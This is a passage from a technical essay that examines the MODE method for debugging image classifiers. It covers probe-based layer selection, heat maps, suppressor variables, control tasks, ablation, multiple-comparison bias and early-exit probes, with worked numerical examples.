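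The distance that the algorithm computes also doesn't match the accuracy that the prose describes. In step 2, "distribution" probably means the share of test images that each label receives. If so, two feature models can have the same distribution but very different accuracies. For example, suppose a test set has 100 images of 5 and 100 of 6. One model confuses 20 images in each direction and the other makes no mistakes. Both label 100 images as 5 and 100 as 6, so the distance is zero, but their accuracies are 80% and 100%. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, a perfect model and one that guesses evenly at random would have almost the same distribution. The search could therefore stop between two layers while accuracy was still rising quickly.

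The distance can also be large when accuracy hasn't changed, for example if most of one layer's model's wrong answers are 5 and the next layer's model gives the same number of wrong answers as 3. A programmer could instead compare the two models' output probabilities on each image and average the distances. That would reveal changed answers that cancel out in the totals, but not whether the new answers were better.

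Ma and colleagues use the test set both to choose the layer, in Algorithm 1, and to measure the repair. They could have chosen the layer on the validation set instead, for which they had set aside 10% of the data. Choosing among three hidden layers probably inflates the final score only slightly, but the bias grows with the number of layers. It also matters more when checking whether the search found the best layer, because that check evaluates the choice on the same images used to make it.

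### Real curves in deeper networks

Ma and colleagues' typical accuracy curve rises, levels off and sometimes falls. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio placed linear probes after the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% at the first block to 31% at the last. Accuracy was still rising at the end of the network, with the last block alone reducing the error from 39% to 31%.

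On these figures, the one-point rule fails badly. Errors after the second, third and fourth blocks were 89%, 88% and 87%. A forward search would stop at the third block and return the second, where a probe gets 11% of the images right. The same search run backward would pass the last nine blocks and stop at the seventh, because the errors at the seventh and eighth blocks were 76% and 77%. It would return the eighth, with 23% accuracy. With a stricter threshold of half a point, the search would find no stopping place, and Algorithm 1 would then return the output layer. These results depend on rounded errors and the simplified rule, so a search using the Bhattacharyya distance might stop elsewhere. They still show the danger of comparing only neighbouring layers, because a brief slowdown during a long improvement looks the same as a plateau.

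In a more extreme experiment, Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer digit classifier with a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network could learn, but probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. If neighbouring probes in that half are about equally poor, a forward search will wrongly identify a saturation point there. An engineer can diagnose the problem from this flat, low stretch, but only by looking at the whole curve.

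Alain and Bengio found that in a small network with two convolutional layers, probes on random, untrained layers reduced the test error on digits from 8% to 2%. A rising accuracy curve therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned good features. On a task this easy, accuracy may also rise by only a few percentage points in total.

The shape of the curve also varies with the architecture. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) probes networks built from logic gates on small photographs. With the usual random wiring, probe accuracy improved little after the early layers and then gradually fell. In a redesigned version that also gave every layer direct access to the input, accuracy rose steadily with depth. The paper presents this rise as consistent with a separate analysis of how training assigns credit within the network, so the curves support that diagnosis. Under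 MODE's classification, poor wiring would be a structural bug, not a training bug. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists as an open problem why studies consistently find that intermediate layers represent features more linearly than the final layer. Without an explanation, nobody can predict from the architecture alone where such a peak will fall.

### Frozen layers and shorter networks

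Ma and colleagues illustrate saturation by plotting accuracy against the number of layers in a network, whereas Algorithm 1 attaches probes at different depths of a single trained network. In a five-layer network, the first three layers learn to produce features for the two layers above them. A network with only three hidden layers learns to classify directly from h3, so it may well be more accurate than a probe at h3 of the five-layer network.

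In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that large image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers build features that a linear probe can separate, and the later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress those features and add little accuracy. They place the start of the tunnel where probe accuracy reaches 95%, or alternatively 98%, of the network's final accuracy.

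| Network and dataset | Layers | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 34 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 34 | 29 | 30 |

VGG-19 and ResNet-34 are standard image classifiers, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These networks have the accuracy plateau that MODE relies on, although in ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, changing the threshold moves the start of the plateau by nine layers.

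Masarczyk and colleagues also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch. These did about as well as the full network unless they had fewer layers than the part before the tunnel. Here the probe curve gave a good estimate of how many layers a new network would need, which supports MODE's use of one curve in place of the other. The full network still depends on its tunnel layers, because its performance dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset those layers' weights to their values from before training. A fault could therefore arise in the tunnel even though the probe curve looks flat there.

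In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at about the fourth layer, so extra layers only lengthened it. This would barely affect the forward search, but it is a serious problem for the backward search. If the last two hidden layers have nearly equal accuracy, the backward search stops after one comparison and returns the last hidden layer, which Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid. It finds a middle layer only if accuracy falls towards the output, as in the invented example. In Masarczyk and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the task the network had learned didn't fall.

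Accuracy on other data did fall. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, probes trained to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100 were usually most accurate on the last layer before the tunnel. This matters for over-fitting bugs caused by distribution shift, because a curve drawn from unfamiliar data may fall in later layers even when the ordinary test curve does not.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used 64 networks and 8,604 probes to test how general the effect is. In one 17-layer network trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, accuracy on the original task reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but average accuracy on eight other datasets began to fall at layer 9, so an engineer who used only the first curve would look five layers too late. When the same architecture was trained on 224-by-224-pixel images, the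 fall began at layer 13. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images weakened the effect, as did training on more classes.

Of the 64 networks, 39 lost more than a fifth of their best accuracy on other datasets by the penultimate layer, and four lost almost nothing. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, only ResNet-50 showed a tunnel. Harun and colleagues warn against generalising from toy datasets, and MODE's test of layer choice used one. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) likewise finds that in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the last layers do worse than the middle layers when new data differ from the training data. These studies trained new probes for new classes. Someone debugging a misread 7 has the same ten classes but a new style of handwriting, so accuracy may drop at a different depth.

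### A curve for the faulty label

Algorithm 1 compares results over all labels and doesn't take the faulty label as an input, so it returns the same layer for every under-fitting bug in a network. The next table adds invented probe accuracies for digit 6.

| Layer | All digits | Digit 6 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 62% | 40% |
| h2 | 81% | 58% |
| h3 | 90% | 70% |
| h4 | 90.5% | 79% |
| h5 | 88% | 78% |

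With 100 images of each digit, h4 recognises nine more 6s than h3 but four fewer images of the other nine digits combined. Overall accuracy has already levelled off at h3, while accuracy on 6 is still rising. A forward search that uses only accuracy on 6 continues past h4, stops at h5 and returns h4. Stipnieks and Busch (2020) describe the search this way in *Debugging*, a set of lecture slides on MODE, where layers are compared only on the test result for the faulty label. This is a sensible correction, but the printed pseudocode doesn't include it.

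A better procedure would be to plot a separate curve for the faulty label, with validation images that are not used to judge the repair. The measure has to match the error. Accuracy on true 6s is suitable for digit 6, but if the network mistakes other digits for 5s, the engineer should count the false 5s at each layer. If an error appears only on a new style of handwriting, the validation images should come from that style.

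This makes the curve noisier. With 100 images and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, so the nine-point rise from h3 to h4 is only fairly convincing and the one-point change to h5 is well within the noise. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 1,600 images of the digit. Comparing both probes on the same images helps somewhat, because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out.

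The engineer can also avoid false stops by comparing each layer with the best one instead of with its neighbour. For example, the rule might select the first layer that reaches 98% of the highest accuracy on the label. For digit 6, the highest accuracy is 79%, so the rule selects h4, the first layer to reach 77.4%. In ResNet-50 it would select the last block, since the one before reaches only 88% of the last block's accuracy. This choice at least correctly reflects the lack of a plateau in the curve. The rule needs probes on all layers, while Algorithm 1 can stop early.

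The saturation point can depend heavily on what the probe has to predict. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet152, a much deeper relative of ResNet-50, the accuracy of a probe separating animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, while the accuracy of a probe for 300 individual classes did not. Accuracy may therefore level off much earlier for an easy label than for a difficult one in the same network, which is another reason to draw separate curves. The paper also notes that probing cannot distinguish the layers after accuracy reaches its final value, even though cluster analysis still finds changes in their structure.

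The best layer also depends on the type of probe. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained probes on a vision transformer to predict how far away objects in a scene are. A linear probe with 769 parameters did best at layer 8, with a mean error of 0.875 metres. A probe with a hidden layer and about 197,000 parameters did best at layer 6, with a higher error of 0.92 metres. The larger probe could represent everything the smaller one could, so the paper attributes its worse result to over-fitting. MODE's feature models use a single new output layer, which reduces this risk.

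An early convolutional layer can produce millions of activations for each image, so investigators must also choose how to reduce them before training a probe. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, and for another large network they gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, found that stronger reduction lowers probe accuracy most in the early layers, where the activations depend heavily on position. Part of the rise in a probe curve may therefore come from the averaging. Richter and colleagues kept a four-by-four grid of values per channel as a compromise.

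### Layer saturation in Delve

The work of Richter and colleagues is the basis of Delve, a software package that measures what it calls "layer saturation". The term has nothing directly to do with accuracy. It describes how many of a layer's dimensions the data occupy:

saturation(l) = directions needed to explain 99% of the variance / dimensions of layer l

To compute a layer's saturation, Delve records how the layer's activations vary together and finds the directions along which they vary most. If 16 directions account for 99% of the variance in h3, which has 64 neurons, its saturation is 25%. Delve's entry in the software directory ecosyste.ms describes saturation as the extent to which the data are "filling up" the layer.

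The two meanings of "saturation" are almost opposite. Layers beyond MODE's saturation point, where accuracy has stopped rising, often have low saturation as measured by Delve. Richter and colleagues call a run of at least three such layers a tail if their average saturation is at least 50% lower than that of the remaining layers. This definition is of little use for the invented classifier, where a tail would take up three of the five hidden layers.

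One experiment compared saturation with probe accuracy in ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 at three image sizes. At 32 by 32 pixels, saturation was high in the early layers and low in the later ones, and probe accuracy rose only in the early layers. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the pattern was reversed. At 224 by 224, the size the network was designed for, processing was spread most evenly across the layers and accuracy was highest. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) reports a tail of low-saturation layers starting at the eighth layer of VGG16, where probe accuracy also stagnates, and links such tails to a mismatch between image size and architecture.

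Removing a tail can improve a network. When Richter and colleagues cut the tail from VGG19 and retrained the rest on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 86.63% to 89.35% and the number of parameters fell from 20.2 million to 2.4 million. But this repair changes the network's structure, which MODE leaves unchanged.

Delve's main advantage is speed. It collects its statistics while the network trains, adding roughly the computation of an extra forward pass, while probes can take more time and memory than the training itself. Its saturation values are also stable, varying less than accuracy did over 100 training runs of VGG16 and of ResNet18. However, the calculation doesn't use the labels, so it can't show that digit 6 saturates later than the others. *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* (2021) adds that the absolute value doesn't indicate how active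 a layer is, and that earlier work had interpreted it only in relation to other layers. Delve could help an engineer decide where to place a few probes in a deep network, but it can't replace probes for diagnosing a fault in one label.

### Cost and replications

In the GitHub project *mode_nn_debugging*, which rebuilds MODE for handwritten digits, fabriceyhc describes layer selection as "extremely time intensive", whereas Ma and colleagues estimate a few minutes at most for each feature model. The project therefore includes a comparison that skips the search and always uses the final layer. Because the remark comes from one developer and includes no timings, it is only a hint of how long the search takes.

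Some of that computation may be avoidable. Algorithm 1 builds a new feature model at every layer, and a direct implementation sends every training image through the frozen layers again in each round of training. Suppose all layers require equal computation and each new output layer trains for ten rounds. With five hidden layers, each image then passes through (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) × 10 = 150 layers, and with 50 hidden layers it passes through 12,750. Saving the activations during a single pass reduces these numbers to 5 and 50. Alain and Bengio recommend this for networks that have finished training. With ResNet-50, they could process about 100 images per second by running the network, but 6,000 per second by using saved activations.

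Independent tests of the layer choice are hard to find. *HUDD* (2022), which presents a rival debugging tool, says that no tool implementing MODE is available and that MODE's repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. *NNrepair* (2021) reports running MODE on two of its own digit classifiers. None of ten runs improved the better classifier, but this tested the whole repair method, so the cause could be a badly chosen layer, badly chosen images, or a network with little room to improve.

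## Reading the chosen layer and testing the choice

When MODE's search has returned a target layer, the next step is to find the features in it that go with the error. Ma and colleagues reuse the probe from the search and treat its weight between a neuron and a label as the neuron's importance for that label. They scale the weights to lie between −1 and 1, and the scaled weights for one label l form its heat map:

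H(l) = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

In the invented digit classifier, h3 has ten heat maps of 64 values each. A value near 1 means the feature counts strongly for the digit, a value near −1 means it counts against the digit, and a value near 0 means it hardly matters. Ma and colleagues chose weights over gradients because a gradient measures only how the output changes when a weight changes slightly, and they wanted to measure the whole feature's influence.

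### Three differential heat maps

MODE subtracts heat maps from one another to isolate the features behind an error. For each label l, it sorts the images into those correctly labelled l, those of other labels that the network called l, and those of l that the network called something else. Write HC(l), HM(l) and HW(l,k) for the heat maps of these groups, where k is the wrong label given to an image of l. For neuron i, the three differential heat maps are

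DHCI(l)ᵢ = HC(l)ᵢ − HC(k)ᵢ, using the k ≠ l that makes the absolute difference smallest

DHMI(l)ᵢ = HM(l)ᵢ − HC(l)ᵢ

DHWI(l)ᵢ = HW(l,k)ᵢ − HC(l)ᵢ, using the k ≠ l with the largest absolute HW(l,k)ᵢ

For under-fitting bugs, DHCI shows features unique to a label, and DHMI shows features behind its false positives. For over-fitting bugs, DHWI shows features behind false negatives. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a network that had learned the digit 0 from small images misread large ones. Its DHWI map highlighted the outline of a larger 0, and from this they knew what kind of image to add to the training data.

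An example with four neurons of h3 and three digits shows how DHCI works. Neuron A responds to a closed lower loop, B to a single curved stroke at the top, C to a flat top stroke, and D to an edge that all three digits share.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC(6) | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| HC(5) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| HC(8) | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 minus 5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
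| 6 minus 8 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| DHCI(6) | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Only B gets a high value, because it is the only feature that separates 6 from both other digits. MODE then scores each candidate training image by the dot product of its activations and the map. Suppose the first candidate, a 6 with a very clear loop, has activations of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0, and the second, with a clear top stroke, has 0.8, 1.6, 0.3 and 1.0. Then

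first image: 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.0 = 0.59

second image: 0.8 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 0.0 = 1.33

MODE ranks the second image higher. But if the network's problem is that it misclassifies 6s as 5s, the loop is one of the best features to reinforce, and DHCI has almost removed it because 8s also have loops. On the "6 minus 5" row alone, the first image scores 3.06 and the second 1.98, so the order reverses. With ten digits, the minimum is taken over nine comparisons, and few features will keep a high value. An engineer who knows which two digits the network confuses would do better to compare only those two.

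### Gaps in the recipe

A probe has one weight for each neuron and label, whichever images pass through it. Taken literally, the method therefore makes HM(5) and HC(5) identical and DHMI(5) zero everywhere. Ma and colleagues write that MODE generates a heat map for each group of images, but they don't explain how. It might train one output layer on all the correctly classified images and another on the misclassified ones, with the network's wrong answers as labels. It might also multiply each weight by the neuron's mean activation in the group. Neuron 12 from the earlier example has a mean activation of 2.1 on correctly read 5s and 2.0 on 6s misread as 5s. With a weight of 0.5, its importance would be almost the same for both groups, at 1.05 and 1.00. Separately trained output layers could give a very different result. The description of the repository cited for the prototype, dnnmode's *buggymodels*,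 mentions only a collection of buggy models, so it doesn't show how MODE generates the maps. DHCI doesn't have this problem, because it compares labels rather than groups.

Ma and colleagues are also unclear about how to use DHMI. In their introduction, they select images in which the features behind the misclassification are strongly present. In a later example, they repair digit 1 with images of 1 that lack those features. Both could work, since training on a 6 that contains a misleading feature teaches the network not to treat that feature as a sign of a 5, and training on a 5 without it teaches the network to rely on other features. But the two strategies need images of different digits, from opposite ends of the ranking. They also don't specify how to combine DHMI and DHCI into one score for an under-fitting bug.

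### What a probe weight measures

Even a well-defined heat map can mislead, because a large weight doesn't always indicate a feature related to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple counterexample. Let z be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let η be noise unrelated to the class. One feature measures x₁ = z + η and a second measures only the noise, x₂ = η. The weights (1, −1) then classify perfectly:

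1 × (z + η) − 1 × η = z

The second feature has as large a weight as the first, although it carries no information about the class. Wilming and colleagues call it a suppressor because the classifier uses it to cancel noise. In the digit network, x₁ might be a loop detector that also reacts to thick strokes, and x₂ a neuron that reacts only to thickness. MODE would then treat thickness as a feature of the digit and select images partly by how thin their strokes are.

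Haufe and colleagues had earlier proposed a correction, which Wilming and colleagues also analyse. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. If z and η both have a variance of 1, the variance of x₁ is 2, the variance of x₂ is 1 and their covariance is 1, so the corrected values are

x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The calculation removes the suppressor. It is quick for a layer of 64 neurons, and an engineer could apply it to MODE's weights before scaling them.

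A second problem is that a neuron's importance in the heat map depends on the scale of its activations. If the activations double and the neuron's probe weight halves, the probe's output stays the same, but the neuron's importance halves. Ma and colleagues scale the weights and don't mention scaling the activations. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation before training the probe would make the weights comparable. The dot product has a similar weakness. If bold strokes in an image raise every activation by half, the image's score also rises by half, whatever features it contains.

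### A separate heat map for each error

HUDD, a debugging tool for image networks in cars, computes a heat map for each misclassified image at each layer instead of using shared probe weights (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020, *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*). It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's score for the label it predicted and passes this score back towards the input. At each step, the method divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two neurons below contribute 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. Each heat map describes how the original network handled one image, while MODE's weights belong to a new output layer that was not part of the original network.

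HUDD then groups misclassified images with similar heat maps. It repeats the grouping at every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups, so it chooses a layer by how well errors separate by cause rather than how well digits separate. For a network that detects where a driver is looking, HUDD sorted 5,371 errors into 16 groups. An engineer who looked at five images from each group would see about 1.5% of the errors. Many of the images came from a simulator, which records settings such as the angle of the head. In 57% to 100% of the groups, depending on the network, at least one setting varied at most half as much as it did across the whole test set. This is evidence from outside the network that the errors in those groups share a cause, and MODE has no such evidence.

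The rule for tightness is also flawed, because it can favour a layer just for having fewer entries. It measures the distance between two heat maps by summing the squared differences over all their entries and taking the square root. Fahmy and colleagues mention one layer of AlexNet with 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries and another with 4,096. If typical differences per entry were the same in both, distances in the larger layer would be √(43,264 / 4,096) ≈ 3.25 times as long. Fahmy and colleagues rescale the values in each layer but do not adjust for the number of entries.

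### Repair results

Ma and colleagues judged MODE by how much it improved a network after retraining. They split each image dataset into 30% for training, 10% for validation, 10% for testing and 50% held in reserve for repairs. They retrained the network in batches, usually of 2,000 new images, using the heat map to select one image for every three chosen at random. After each batch they checked the test accuracy, and they stopped once it had risen both overall and for the faulty label, and the label no longer lagged far behind.

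For comparison, they used images from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network learns to produce artificial images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The next table gives the results for the under-fitting bug in MNIST-1, the smallest of their digit classifiers.

| Method | New images | Time | Accuracy, all digits | Accuracy, faulty digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
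| before repair | | | 88% | 74% |
| MODE | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 93% | 94% |
| best of 14 GANs | 20,000 | 62 minutes | 90% | 83% |
| retraining on misclassified images | | | 86% | 80% |

Elsewhere in the paper, what seems to be the same experiment uses 40,000 GAN images. Across 15 digit and clothing classifiers, MODE raised the average accuracy on the faulty label from 75% to 93%, while the best GAN for each classifier raised it to 85%.

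The 20-point gain on MNIST-1 is far too large to be noise, since the test set has roughly 600 or 700 images of the digit. Checking the test set after each batch can inflate a result, but MODE stopped after the first batch, while the GAN figure is the best of 14. The cause of the gain is less clear. MODE used real images from the reserved half of the dataset, whereas the GAN images were artificial and some were too noisy for people to read. The mix of digits also differed. If all 500 selected images show the faulty digit, as in an example with digit 1, and so do a tenth of the 1,500 random ones, that digit makes up about a third of MODE's batch. That alone could make the network predict the digit more often and so raise its accuracy on images of that digit. Overall accuracy also rose, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply at the expense of other digits.

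A fairer comparison covers three other tasks, where MODE and random selection each added 1,000 real images.

| Task and bug | Before | MODE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| face recognition, over-fitting | 65% | 84% | 72% |
| face recognition, under-fitting | 64% | 86% | 70% |
| eyeglasses, over-fitting | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| eyeglasses, under-fitting | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| age group, over-fitting | 13% | 38% | 33% |
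| age group, under-fitting | 11% | 36% | 25% |

Accuracy on the faulty label rose by an average of about 19 points with MODE and 9 with random images, so nearly half the improvement did not depend on the heat map. In another test, on six networks without obvious faults, both methods used GAN images, and MODE's overall accuracy was about four points higher on average. Selecting images with the heat map therefore seems to help with both real and artificial images.

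None of this isolates the effect of the layer choice. MNIST-1 may not even have had a hidden layer, since it has about 7,000 parameters and a classifier that joins 784 pixels directly to ten outputs has 784 × 10 + 10 = 7,850. A fully connected network of about that size could have only one hidden layer of at most ten neurons, although a convolutional network could have more. The best evidence for the layer choice remains the test on four networks that classify digits, where the chosen layer gave the highest accuracy after repair.

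To separate the effects, an engineer could run four repairs with the same number of real images. The first would add random images, and the second would add random images with extra examples of the faulty digit. The third would use the same mixture as the second but select the images with a neighbouring layer's heat map, and the fourth would select them with the chosen layer's heat map. The difference between the last two results would measure the benefit of the layer choice. Fahmy and colleagues controlled one of these factors, the number of images, by labelling equally many for HUDD and its baselines, and they repeated each experiment ten times. The rough comparison between HUDD and MODE is much less controlled. On the eyeglasses task, HUDD raised overall accuracy from 84% to 97% and MODE raised it from 83% to 89%, but the networks had different architectures.

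### Repeating the diagnosis next door

An engineer can test a layer choice with less work by repeating the diagnosis at the adjacent layers. Comparing the heat maps directly is pointless because the neurons of h2, h3 and h4 don't correspond to each other, but each layer also ranks the same candidate images. Suppose the reserve holds 3,500 images of 6 and each layer selects 500. Two random selections would share about 500 × 500 / 3,500 ≈ 71 images. If h3 and h4 share 430, the choice between them barely matters for the repair. If they share only 90, the selection depends almost entirely on the layer, and the engineer needs evidence that h3 is the right one.

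### Control labels

High probe accuracy at a layer may reflect the probe's own ability to learn and not the features in the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on labels that mean nothing. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could only succeed by memorising words. They define

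selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the layer.

Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers.

| Layer | Accuracy | Selectivity |
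|---|---|---|
| untrained layer | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

The first layer is slightly better by accuracy, but the second is clearly better by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their tags without any knowledge of grammar. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. They also write that selectivity was higher on the second layer for all probes and both of their tasks, but when predicting grammatical links between words, their simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

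Later work disputes how much the control shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the control a pure memorisation task, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74.48% on the control, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, but its other tests showed the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded from the activations, and reports that this needs less tuning of the probe than selectivity does. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them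 as a baseline for probes.

Photographs and digits don't recur as words do, so an engineer has to find some other property that the probe could exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which hidden states of a language model recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the model's reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

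In the digit classifier, a probe trained to separate false 5s from correctly read images could mislead in the same way. Sixteen of the 40 false 5s are 6s, so a probe that only recognises 6s will look informative about the error. A suitable control is a probe trained after shuffling the "false 5" and "correct" labels within each true digit. If the probe on h3 clearly beats the control and the probe on h5 does not, h3 contains information about the error itself.

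### Ablating the suspected features

Probes and heat maps describe associations, so the engineer still has to check whether the original network uses the suspected features. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) suggests eliminating features or components and testing the system again as a form of debugging. In practice, this means fixing the suspected neurons at their average activation in the original network, running the test images and counting each kind of error. As a control, the engineer does the same to equally many random neurons of similar activity. The results for h3 might look like this:

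| Neurons fixed in h3 | False 5s | Missed 5s | All other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 4 | 60 |
| three suspects | 22 | 6 | 63 |
| three random neurons | 39 | 5 | 66 |

Fixing the suspect neurons removes 18 false 5s and adds five errors of other kinds, while fixing random neurons makes the network slightly worse. This supports the diagnosis. If the false 5s had fallen to 22 but the missed 5s had risen to 30, the suspects would simply be features of the digit 5, and fixing them would have made the network less likely to answer 5 in general.

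The programme of the software-testing conference ISSTA (2024) lists a tool called IDNN that extends this check to repairing the network. It isolates a very small set of neurons responsible for a fault, and its developers report better results than earlier tools on three tasks, including improving performance on a weak class.

Ablation can miss a feature that other neurons duplicate. It can also wrongly implicate a suppressor, because removing one lets the noise back in. Wilming and colleagues calculate that methods which remove or shuffle features assign importance to suppressors. A successful ablation at h3 doesn't show that h3 was the best layer, since the feature may have come from h2 and could be removed there just as well. Running the same test on the suspects from h2 and h4 would check this.

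### The best of many layers

Every layer an engineer tries is another chance for a good score by luck. Suppose 40 layers contain no information at all about an error, and the engineer tests a probe on each with 200 cases, half of them errors. Each probe is then guessing, so its accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points. If the layers' results are independent, the highest of 40 such scores lies on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean:

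50% + 2.16 × 3.5 points ≈ 58%

For a single layer chosen in advance, 58% would be fairly good evidence, since a guessing probe reaches it less than 2% of the time. For the best of 40 independent layers, it is what guessing produces. The best score would have to reach about 61% before chance explained it less than 5% of the time. More cases help far more than fewer layers do, as the expected best scores show:

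| Useless layers tried | 200 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 51% |
| 40 | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 59% | 53% |

The accuracies of probes on different layers aren't independent, because each layer computes its activations from earlier ones and all the probes use the same images. This makes the bias smaller. If every pair of accuracies has a correlation of 0.8, the 2.16 is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45 and the expected best score falls to about 53%. The correlation is rarely known, but the engineer can test the result without it by shuffling the error labels, rerunning the entire search over all layers, recording the best score and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The activations stay the same, so the shuffled searches preserve the correlation between layers. If only 30 of the 1,000 shuffled searches reach the real best score, luck is an unlikely explanation.

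The search on shuffled labels must repeat every choice made in the real search. *Sparse network-based models for patient classification using fMRI* classifies patients from connections between brain regions. To test which connections matter, it permutes the labels and reruns the whole classification procedure. For a neural network, the procedure to rerun includes choosing the layer, the type of probe, the probe's settings and the suspected neurons.

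The simplest protection is to choose the layer on one set of images and confirm it on another that played no part in the search, as MODE's evaluation didn't. The confirmation tests only one layer and one set of suspects, so it needs no correction for the 39 layers that were not chosen. With only 40 false 5s, setting half aside leaves just 20 for choosing the layer. The engineer can divide them into five groups of eight, choose the layer using four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test once. Each test then uses errors that had no influence on that choice. If the five rounds pick h3, h3, h4, h3 and h3, the choice is reasonably stable, but if they pick a different layer each time, the engineer should collect more errors before trusting any of them.

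## Choosing layers to catch single wrong predictions

A monitor runs alongside a trained network and raises an alarm when a single prediction looks doubtful. It has to assess each image separately and without the true label, whereas explaining why a network misreads 6s takes a batch of errors with known labels. A layer that reveals one error may not reveal another.

### Correct answers in earlier layers

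In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) use "overthinking" for cases where a network could have answered correctly from an inner layer. They attached six probes to each of four types of image classifier, at points where the network had completed about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. If a probe is right, the layers above it waste computation and can also turn the right answer into a wrong one, which Kaya and colleagues call the destructive effect.

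The main example is VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network misclassified 41% of the test images, and for 16 of those 41 percentage points at least one probe had the right label. Grouped by the earliest correct probe, from first to sixth, those 16 points split into 3, 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1. Switching to any single layer would therefore gain almost nothing. The best probe reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the network itself. Someone who always knew which of the seven answers to trust, from the six probes and the network's output, would reach 75%.

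Kaya and colleagues report the same gap for three datasets and state that the destructive effect accounts for up to half of a network's errors. The fourth column below shows the gap divided by the average error of the four networks. The last column shows the chance that at least one of six independent random guesses is correct, which is 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% with ten labels.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy lost | Share of errors | Six random guesses |
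|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 points | about half | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 13 points | about 43% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14 points | about a third | 3% |

On CIFAR-10, probes that find the right label by chance could explain much of the effect. Real probes agree with one another far more than random guesses do, which makes chance hits rarer, but their predictions are also limited to plausible labels, which makes chance hits more common. With 100 or 200 classes, chance explains very little, so the inner layers did hold a better answer for many of the misclassified images.

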